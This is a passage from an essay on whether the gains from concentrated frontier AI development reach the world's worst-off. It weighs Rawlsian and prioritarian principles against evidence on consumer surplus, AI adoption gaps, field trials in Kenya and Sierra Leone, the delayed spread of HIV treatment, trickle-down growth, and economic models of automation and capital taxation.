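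Frontier AI lends some support to Beitz's argument. Its chips come largely from Taiwan, low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya label its data, and its customers live nearly everywhere. Defenders of Rawls can cite Amodei's observation that corruption and weak institutions hold back an economy in ways that intelligence alone cannot fix. That affects how fast the poorest countries could benefit, but it does not show that they have no claim to a share. Prioritarians can avoid much of the dispute. As Parfit says, if a benefit matters more because its recipient is badly off, it makes no difference whether she belongs to the same community as anyone else.

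How we define benefit to the worst-off can reverse the verdict. The example could also include the poorest people in a country with no AI companies, and a new arrangement, D, that shares the gains across borders.

| Arrangement | Worst-off at home | Worst-off abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A: dispersed development | 10 | 4 |
| B: concentrated, unshared | 12 | 5 |
| C: concentrated, shared at home | 18 | 5 |
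| D: concentrated, shared across borders | 14 | 8 |

The difference principle favors C if applied nationally and D if applied globally. C is no better than B for the worst-off people in the world. Altman's proposed American Equity Fund could likewise fully satisfy the national principle while doing nothing for the worst-off globally. Rawls could still approve of the fund. On his view, a country such as Malawi, if it counted as burdened, would have a claim on the United States for help in building decent institutions, but not for a share of what AI companies earn.

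## Gains through cheaper and better services

A farmer in Malawi who owns no AI shares and receives no dividend might still gain from frontier AI by using it or by using something other people made with it. This version of the delivery premise seems to require the least political action, because nobody has to raise a tax or hand out money. But the developer has to pass the gains on to its customers, and the worst-off have to be among those customers or benefit from what those customers produce.

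### How buyers gain from an invention

Economists measure a buyer's gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most she would pay for something and the price she pays. A shopkeeper who would pay up to $30 a month for help with her accounts, and gets it for $10, gains a surplus of $20 a month. If the help is free, her surplus is $30.

Competition largely determines how much of an invention's value reaches buyers. Suppose human translators charge $100 for a contract, and an AI system can do the same job at a cost of $10. While only one company has such a system, it can charge $95, keep $85 and leave the customer $5 better off. Once a second company builds a comparable system, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price moves towards $10. The customer then gains nearly $90 on each contract, and the inventor keeps almost nothing. Even a slightly worse translation from an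 imitator, sold at $15, limits what anyone can charge for the better one.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. They kept around 7 percent at first, and competition then reduced those profits by about 20 percent a year. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a firm earns above the normal return on its capital because it has innovated. Nordhaus used productivity growth in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001 to measure how far innovation had lowered costs, then used data on prices and profits to estimate how much of the savings firms had kept rather than passed on.

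A simplified formula shows how these numbers fit together. Let *a* be the share of an innovation's yearly value that the innovator keeps at first, *d* the rate at which that share erodes, and *r* the rate at which we discount future gains. If the innovation is worth the same amount every year, the innovator's share of its total value is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*).

With *a* at 7 percent, *d* at 20 percent and *r* at 9 percent, this comes to 2.2 percent. But frontier AI has few sellers and enormous entry costs, so a developer might keep a larger share at first and lose it more slowly. If it began with 30 percent and lost 5 percent of that share each year, its overall share would be about 19 percent, nearly nine times Nordhaus's figure. Buyers would still get about four-fifths of the value.

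So far, imitation in AI looks fast. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* recorded a steep fall in the price of older capabilities. Using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. This is strong evidence for the delivery premise, but it applies less well to the newest models, because copying a months-old model mainly lowers the price of that model. Even if competition eliminates developers' profits, the few companies that own most of the chips may keep theirs.

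Nordhaus's estimate is also awkward for defenders of concentrated development to cite, because it depends on rivals and imitators. The more completely one company controlled frontier AI, the less reason we would have to expect it to keep only 2 percent.

Even if developers keep only a small share of the gains, the rest could be divided very unequally among buyers. Consumer surplus is based on what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. A banker might pay $500 for a report that saves her an afternoon, while a mother with $2 to spare can pay at most $2 for advice that saves her child's sight. If both get the service free, the banker's surplus is at least 250 times as large. Total surplus can therefore be huge even if the worst-off get very little, and Nordhaus did not try to estimate how it was divided among buyers.

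### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular estimates of AI use, which count people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period, whether or not they paid. The first three rows of the table below come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from a Chinese news report on the next update, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

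| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes AI adoption in early 2026 as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, with adoption rising by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. But the North started from a higher level, and the two grew at nearly the same proportional rate, so the ratio between them has hardly changed since early 2025. Whether the South is falling behind depends on the measure used, though a stable ratio does not help people who still have no access.

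The estimates have limits. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimates depend heavily on those adjustments in places where most people go online by phone. Microsoft also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

The "Global South" is also a broad category, and many of its AI users live in middle-income countries. These countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, accounted for more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations*. That is less than their share of the world's population, which is about three-quarters, but it is still remarkable for a product that was less than three years old. In October 2023, New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* warned that a handful of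 rich nations would take most of the proceeds of generative AI, and called for developing countries to have access to cutting-edge models. Access has since spread faster than that warning might have suggested, but the revenue figures for American and Chinese developers suggest that the proceeds have not.

### What keeps the poorest out

Microsoft reports that 89 percent of people in the Global South have electricity, 66 percent have internet access and 48 percent have basic digital skills. In the Global North, 90 percent have internet access and 70 percent have basic digital skills. Dividing AI use by digital skills gives about 39 AI users for every 100 people with those skills in the North and 32 in the South. The comparison is rough because Microsoft counts AI users only among people of working age, but it suggests that most of the gap in AI use comes from older gaps in electricity, internet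 access and education, which a better model or a cheaper subscription would not close.

The problem is most severe in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 900 million people are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. The region has 18 percent of the world's population but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity. The World Bank's economists think that technology is no longer the main bottleneck for developing countries, because cloud services have made powerful tools cheaper. They recommend "small AI", meaning modest tools adapted to a particular task and place. For example, the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes tools that identify a crop disease from a photograph and do most of the processing on the phone, so farmers in remote areas need little mobile data.

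Language is another barrier. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, as the World Bank notes, and developers have far too little text in many languages of poorer countries to train models well. Performance in a language can improve, and Microsoft partly attributes the recent growth of AI use in Asia to better performance in local languages. The share of people using AI rose by 43 percent in South Korea and 34 percent in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. But those are rich countries with an enormous amount of written text. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone.

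Users of free versions still have to pay for a phone and mobile data, and they usually get tighter limits or weaker models. A paid plan at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is 0.3 percent of average income in the United States and 12 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, using the income figures in Amodei's essay. The poorest Africans earn much less than the average. Sellers can charge less in poorer countries, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it launched a plan in India at 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Charging different prices lets a company extract more from rich customers, but it can also bring in buyers whom a single world price would exclude.

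In the most hopeful official forecast, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Gains through cheaper and better services therefore also depend on politics, because a government, a donor or a regulated utility has to bring electricity to a village before competition between AI companies can help the people who live there.

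### Who gains once they have access

The most encouraging evidence about less skilled users comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. The company introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and workers could use, edit or ignore them.

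Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained roughly a third, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. New staff with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as staff with more than six months did without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think this happened because the assistant, trained on the company's past conversations, learned what the best workers did and passed it on to the others.

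That levelling effect is real, but it occurred among people who already had jobs, computers and reliable internet connections. The work also suited the tool, because the problems were fairly similar and the assistant could learn from thousands of the company's good answers.

Running a small business is much less predictable. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI adviser on business owners in Kenya. The 640 owners ran businesses ranging from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School's *AI Widening Gap Between High and Low Performers*. Half, chosen at random, could put questions to a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp. The other half received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then surveyed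 revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

They could not detect an average effect on either. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for managers by the same team, attributes the weaker owners' results to generic or misleading suggestions that they lacked the judgement to filter out.

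GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and a newer assistant would probably give less bad advice. The split between high and low performers also comes from subgroups of a fairly small trial. Even so, the result is troubling for the delivery premise. The struggling owners had free access to a frontier model and ended up poorer, which contradicts even the weak claim that they will gain something.

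Average profit can rise even when poorer business owners lose money. Suppose a struggling shop earns $100 a month and a thriving one earns $300. If the first shop's profit falls by 10 percent and the second's rises by 15 percent, they will earn $90 and $345. Average profit will have risen from $200 to $217.50, or nearly 9 percent. A minister could then announce that AI had raised the incomes of small businesses, even though the poorer owner earns $10 a month less than before.

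Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google and the organisation Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone, a much poorer country than Kenya, to test a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini model. The trial included 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced the lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers of the other classes received the same training but taught as usual. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

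Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations over eight weeks, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is high partly because pupils in those countries usually learn little in a year.

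Pupils with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini. The effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil the same distance below gained only about 0.06. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this on behalf of Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and says that tools should deliver the largest gains to the pupils who need them most. The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and digital literacy hold weaker pupils back, and they do not expect better models alone to solve this.

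The difference principle allows the wider gap in Sierra Leone unless another feasible programme would do more for the weakest pupils. A weak pupil who gains 0.06 is still better off than without Gemini, but she might gain more if the same money were spent on reading lessons. The trial did not make that comparison. Its weakest pupils were also not the country's worst-off children. Fewer than two-thirds of children in Sierra Leone finish junior secondary school, so many of the poorest were not in those classrooms. The trial also supplied much of what the rest of the country lacks, including tablets or computers, trained teachers and a field worker at each school to charge the devices and fix faults.

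The customer-support study is the only one of the three in which the weakest participants clearly gained most. In Kenya and Sierra Leone, participants had to form useful questions and judge the answers, which people already good at the task could do better. This explanation fits the three results, but nobody has tested it across them. If it is right, the weakest gain more from AI when it supplies the judgement they lack than when they have to supply it themselves.

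### Unequal access to AI agents

AI agents might supply more of that judgement, because they carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision instead of just giving advice. They could also create a new kind of inequality. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents, and divides access into availability, quality and quantity.

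*Availability* is whether a person can use at least one agent. The agent must be on sale and legal where she lives, and she needs the infrastructure to run it. She must also be able to afford it, understand it and use it in a language she knows. A country may meet the first three conditions while many of its people don't meet the last three.

*Quality* covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which outside tools and databases it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. Falling prices may give poor users an agent that reasons well, but a bank or a software platform may still deny it access to the systems it needs.

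*Quantity* is how many agents a person can run at once. Someone with a thousand agents can search every supplier or try many solutions in parallel, and several modest agents sometimes outperform one advanced agent. The advantage does not grow indefinitely, because very similar agents tend to duplicate each other's work.

Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. Companies have reason to offer a cheap agent to attract users and to reserve better planning, more tools or large numbers of agents for those who can pay. For many purposes a basic agent may be good enough. One that reliably fills in benefit forms would help a poor family a great deal, and the family would lose nothing if a richer household had a better one.

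When AI agents negotiate against each other, people can value having an agent and still be worse off than if no one had one. For example, a tenant might use a free AI agent to negotiate rent with a landlord's expensive one. If the landlord's agent is better at negotiating, the tenant may pay more than if she and the landlord had negotiated themselves. Consumer surplus does not capture this loss because it measures what a buyer gains from her own purchase, not what she loses from someone else's. A falling price for basic agents is therefore weak evidence that their users are better off overall.

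Sharp and colleagues point out that poorer users may also come to depend more heavily on agents, because they have fewer alternatives when the service fails or its terms change. One proposal they find promising is to treat access to agents as one of Rawls's primary goods. A just society would then have to guarantee everyone an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better agents or more of them.

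### The delay in HIV treatment

People can benefit from AI without using it, for example by taking a medicine that a model helped to discover. Amodei finds this route the most promising for poor countries, and the history of HIV drugs gives some idea of how long it can take.

By 1996, doctors knew that a combination of three antiretroviral drugs could control HIV. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by over 40 percent the following year. The treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where hardly anyone could pay that. Millions had died of AIDS by the end of 2003, when the World Health Organization estimated that only about 400,000 of the roughly 6 million people in low- and middle-income countries who urgently needed the drugs were receiving them.

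The price fell first, when the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the three-drug HIV combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in February 2001 for $350 per patient a year. Cipla could do this because Indian law at the time granted patents on methods of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. Two months later, under pressure from activists, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that would have allowed cheaper imports. In November, members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health.

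Imitation had cut the price by more than 96 percent, much as the theory of consumer surplus predicts, but only where the law allowed imitators to sell. A person living on a dollar a day still could not pay $350 a year for medicine. Treatment spread when other people paid for it, mainly through the Global Fund, an international financing body founded in 2002, and PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme announced in 2003. Governments and charities also had to build clinics, train staff and find patients.

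In 2016, for the first time, more than half of all people with HIV were receiving treatment, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. That was twenty years after the breakthrough, though doctors had at first reserved the drugs for patients with advanced disease. For half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries in five to ten years, as Amodei guesses, AI would have to speed up manufacturing, regulation and delivery as well as discovery, or somebody would have to start paying much sooner.

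New medicines can reach poor countries faster than they once did. In June 2025, American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV with a list price of about $28,000 a year. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November, and generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it in 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027 for about $40 a year. The delay shrank from years to months because the licences, buyers and clinics that did not exist in 1996 were already in place.

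## Gains through wages, growth and taxes

A household that never uses AI, and never takes a medicine that AI helped to discover, can still gain from it in two ways. Someone in the household may earn more because the economy has grown, provided employers want the household's work. The government may also tax the companies that profit from AI, or their owners, and spend the money on a clinic, a school or a monthly payment. This depends on the government being able to collect the tax and choosing to spend it on the poor.

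### The trickle-down claim

People who expect gains at the top to spread downward without deliberate redistribution seldom call this trickle-down, which is a critic's term. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), for example, write of a "trickle-down dogma" in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. Supporters talk about investment and growth instead, and their reasoning is standard economics. The owner of a successful company saves much of her profit and invests it in equipment, which lets her workers produce more per hour. Other employers would then be glad to hire them, so she has to pay them more to keep them, even if she isn't generous and the government does nothing.

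This can fail in two ways. If the workers have few other employers to turn to, the owner can keep the extra output. And if the new equipment does the work instead of helping people do it, she may not need the workers at all.

### Growth and the incomes of the poor

The best evidence for the claim is that poor people's incomes usually rise when their country's average income does. *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay, 2013) uses household surveys from 118 countries over four decades. The average income of the poorest fifth grows faster or slower than the national average only if their share of total income changes. In 299 periods of at least five years, that share barely changed on average, and its changes had no systematic relation to growth. When a country's average income grew one percentage point faster, the income of its poorest fifth tended to grow about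 one point faster too.

Differences in national growth accounted for 62 percent of the variation in how fast the poorest fifth's incomes grew, and changes in their share of income accounted for the other 38 percent. In East Asia, faster growth tended to come with a falling share for the poor, but the region also grew fastest, averaging 3.4 percent a year, and its poor gained more than the poor anywhere else.

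Growth of 10 percent gives $50 to someone with $500 and $5,000 to someone with $50,000, so equal percentage gains are very unequal in money. The surveys also measure what households spend or receive, and for the richer countries they measure income after taxes and benefits. Some of the gains therefore reached the poor through government redistribution rather than trickle-down. Dollar and colleagues show that growth usually reached the poor, but they don't establish how. They looked for policies that raised the poor's share, from openness to trade to spending on schools, and found almost no reliable pattern.

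Pritchett (2024), in *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing*, goes further, arguing that growth has been both necessary and sufficient for large reductions in poverty, and that every country with a high income per head, with one exception, has also reached high levels of basics such as health, schooling and shelter. At the start of his data (1987 for Denmark), the poorest tenth of Danes had about $18 a day, adjusted for local prices, while the richest tenth of Bangladeshis had $6. No redistribution within Bangladesh could have brought its people near Danish living standards. Consumption there later grew about one percentage point a year faster for the rich than for the poor, but extreme poverty still fell enormously.

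Pritchett calls this relationship "a fact, but not a theorem". His finding about poverty concerns growth in the *median* household's consumption. He accepts that growth might do almost nothing for wellbeing if all the gains went to the richest, but he presents evidence that this has rarely happened. Whether it could happen with AI depends on why past growth reached ordinary households.

### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

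Britain was the first country to industrialise, but its workers may have waited a long time to benefit. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Average real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, even though the economy expanded. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share more than doubled. Allen's explanation is close to the one supporters of the trickle-down claim would give. New technology made capital scarce and raised the rate of profit from about 10 percent a year to over 20, and owners invested those profits. By mid-century they had built up enough capital to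 meet the demand, and wages then rose with productivity.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this with newer data. He separates what workers could buy with their pay from what that pay cost employers, measured in the goods the employers sold. British cotton cloth was becoming much cheaper, so a given wage bought more cloth but not much more bread. Measured against the price of everything Britain produced, pay roughly kept up with output per worker after 1800. Labour's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners. Crafts concludes that anyone who wants a historical example of rapid labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

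The worst-off needed pay that could buy more, and even Crafts finds that real earnings lagged behind output. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as real earnings. He blames slow productivity growth more than greedy employers, and notes that such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Wage estimates for the period differ widely. Two rival series show real earnings rising by 35 or 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would remove most or all of the lag, though Crafts does not prefer them.

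So the British case supports the trickle-down claim over a century, but much less over a working life. Anyone who uses it to defend concentrated AI development should say how long the poor would have to wait to benefit.

### Tax cuts for the rich

Tax policy offers a more direct test of whether money left with the rich reaches everyone else. Hope and Limberg (2020), in *The economic consequences of major tax cuts for the rich*, studied 18 rich democracies over five decades. They identified every major cut by combining several measures of tax on high incomes, capital and inheritances. They then matched each country that made a cut with similar countries that did not, and compared how their economies changed over the following years.

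On average, a major tax cut raised the richest 1 percent's share of pre-tax income by more than 0.7 percentage points and had no detectable effect on economic growth or unemployment. National economies vary too much to rule out a small benefit to growth, but the large benefit that governments often promised did not appear.

A defender of AI companies can fairly reply that AI fortunes, unlike tax cuts, come with a new technology that might raise output everywhere. That answers the objection to the fortunes, but it doesn't support the argument that taxing them would leave everyone else worse off. Hope and Limberg's evidence goes against that argument, at least for taxes in the range rich democracies have tried.

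### When AI replaces human work

In the past, new machines needed people to run them, so investment in machines raised the demand for people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model what happens if that changes. They write output, *Y*, as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *S*), where *S* = *G*(*H*, *AI*).

*K* is physical capital, which includes chips, data centres and robots as well as ordinary buildings and machinery. *S* is cognitive work, the thinking that directs the machines. People supply some of it (*H*) and AI software supplies the rest (*AI*). Physical capital and cognitive work are complements, because each is useless without the other.

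The relation between people and software can take different forms. One formula that covers them is

*S* = (*βH*^*ω* + (1 − *β*)*AI*^*ω*)^(1/*ω*).

The weight *β* reflects how much human work counts, and *ω* reflects how easily AI can replace it. If *ω* is negative, AI is a tool that needs a person, and more AI makes people more valuable. If *ω* is between zero and one, AI can do the work alone. Suppose *β* is one half, *H* and *AI* both start at 1, and the amount of AI then grows ninefold while the amount of human work stays the same.

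| | Cognitive work done | Human share of the pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 50% |
| After AI grows, as a tool (*ω* = −1) | 1.8 | 90% |
| After AI grows, as a full substitute (*ω* = 1) | 5 | 10% |

When AI is a tool, even unlimited AI could not raise cognitive work above 2 in this example, because people are the bottleneck. Because people are scarce relative to software, they are well paid and software becomes cheap. When AI is a substitute, far more work gets done and people receive a much smaller share of the pay. Both results assume that each input is paid roughly in line with what it adds to output.

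Growiec and colleagues also consider a middle case in which AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others. People move into the tasks AI can't do alone. In the long run, those tasks limit the rest of the economy, so the people who do them earn a good share of national income. This case could last for decades, and a version of the trickle-down claim might well be true while it does.

If AI can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, because anyone with suitable hardware can copy software in moments, but building a chip factory takes time and materials. Physical capital's share of income then tends to one and labour's to zero. AI software's share also tends to zero, perhaps after a temporary boom. In the model, therefore, owners of hardware, such as the cloud companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, gain more in the long run than developers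 of AI models.

The model describes where an economy would end up under each assumption. It does not predict when the economy would get there, or show that AI will become a full substitute. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out the details of markets and people's preferences, and use the model mainly to compare policies for sharing the income from capital.

A falling labour share need not mean falling wages, because output may rise faster than the share falls. But if real output tripled while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, total labour income would halve.

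| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |

Total wages rise only if output grows by a larger factor than the labour share shrinks. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Total wages then halve, from 60 to 30. If the share had fallen only to 20 percent, wages would have stayed at 60, and at 30 percent they would have risen by half, to 90.

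Taxes could make up the loss. If a tax did not reduce output, taking 11 percent of the income from capital and paying it to workers would restore their income to 60. Tripling that income, to match the economy's growth, would take about 56 percent. Such an economy would have more than enough money to make every worker better off, but workers would depend on the government rather than their employers for that gain.

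### Who would own the capital

Workers who owned a good deal of capital would not need the tax, because they would gain as owners what they lost in wages, but most workers own little. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, describes American inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. A cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots, so its value would gain little from automation.

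The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more machines than workers could use, the return on machines fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. That correction disappears if robots can do the work themselves. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could then settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

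Unequal returns could push inequality higher, because founders, employees and large investors own most of the shares in private companies, which tend to grow fastest when they are young. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 percent now, according to Trammell and Patel. They conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

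Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share but doubts that labour's share would fall to almost nothing. It would fall that far only if people had no advantage over machines at any task, or if investment stayed profitable however much capital already existed. Shortages of land or energy could make further investment less profitable. Rapid progress also makes equipment such as AI chips obsolete, and investors need a higher return to make up for it. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60 or 70 percent. In the worked example above, that would leave workers better off than before, though the owners would have gained far more.

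Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as employers still need them. Suppose savers will invest only if they keep at least 4 percent a year, and the government takes half of their return. They will fund only projects that earn at least 8 percent. Projects that would have earned between 4 and 8 percent go unfunded, so workers have less equipment and lower wages. This is the trickle-down mechanism in reverse, and the argument is sound as long as capital and labour are complements.

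The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different stages of automation. Albrecht is concerned with the transition, and Trammell and Patel with an economy in which labour is no longer a bottleneck. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth, and by more than a similar tax does today, but think it is still worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people keep repeating the same arguments about the economics of AI because they leave their key assumptions unstated. Much depends here on whether human work is assumed to be still scarce. Taxing capital heavily too early could lower wages, but if a government waits too long, workers may already have lost most of their income.

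A government might also find that the capital had left. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new money in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much after around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year in an automated economy, this takes one year. A single country would therefore have the most trouble securing tax revenue in an automated economy, where workers would most need it.

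### Poor countries

Many poor countries have grown by making clothes, toys and other simple goods more cheaply than countries with expensive workers could. AI might remove that advantage. Korinek and Stiglitz model a poor country that sells its labour to the world in the form of such goods. Rich countries combine the goods with capital, and world output is

*Y* = *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *α* is capital's share of income. Automation raises *α*. Labour earns (1 − *α*) × *Y* / *L* per unit, so automation has two opposite effects on the poor country. World output, *Y*, rises, but labour's share of it, 1 − *α*, falls.

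With two units of capital per unit of labour, a rise in *α* from 0.4 to 0.5 increases world output by about 7 percent but reduces labour's earnings by about 11 percent. The country that exports its labour becomes poorer in absolute terms even though the world becomes richer. This loss is not certain, however. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the same change raises labour's earnings by about 5 percent, because labour is then so scarce that the extra output outweighs its smaller share.

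A government could tax those who gained and compensate those who lost within its own country, but in this example the winners live abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global institution can make such transfers, and that governments mainly care about their own citizens. In their simplest model, higher profits encourage investment, which raises wages again in the long run. But those later gains might go instead to skilled workers or to the owners of land and natural resources. Countries that export oil or minerals could lose in a similar way if AI helped factories use less of these materials.

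Trammell and Patel expect the main cause of catch-up growth to disappear. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because they had many workers who could produce much more with imported machines and methods. If machines no longer needed workers, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Natural resources would not make up for this, since they earn only about 5 percent of the world's income and foreigners already own many of those in poor countries.

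Researchers at Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, are more hopeful that AI's benefits will eventually reach poor countries, but worried about the delay. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. The new technology did reach Mali, but so slowly that Britain's income per head went from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times Mali's today.

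*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the model behind that argument. A firm automates a task once a machine costs less than a worker. In poor countries, workers cost less, and machines cost more to install because power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to workers there as in rich countries, and the cost of machines halves every three years, poor countries will automate about ten years later. That lag is roughly in line with history. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years later, and then used them less intensively.

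In Latham-Proença's central scenario, growth in rich countries rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over fifteen years, as machines take over every task. Poor countries get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Under these settings, income per head rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 with the delay, compared with about $108,000 without it and about $7,800 with no boost from AI.

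Even the late adopters do very well in this scenario, which would support the weak claim that the poor will gain something from AI. But the scenario is not a forecast. Latham-Proença takes the 18 percent growth rate from another model, which assumes full automation. If machines took over only half of the remaining human tasks, growth would reach 7.7 percent and the delay would cost poor countries a little under half of their potential income. He also assumes that the full boost eventually arrives. His model leaves out trade, changes in export prices and the ownership of AI capital, the channels through which Korinek and Stiglitz, and Trammell and Patel, expect poor countries to lose.

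Who owns the capital could matter even if the boost arrives on time. Growiec and colleagues include a term for the share of a country's capital that foreigners own, since the income from it goes abroad. An American company might build an automated factory in Malawi that doubled the district's recorded output while employing almost nobody. Malawi could tax the factory, but if it needed no local workers, the company could just as easily build it in a country that taxed it less, so Malawi might have to keep the tax very low.

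### American pay and jobs in late 2026

The United States has the largest AI industry and good economic statistics, so an effect on workers might show up there first. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

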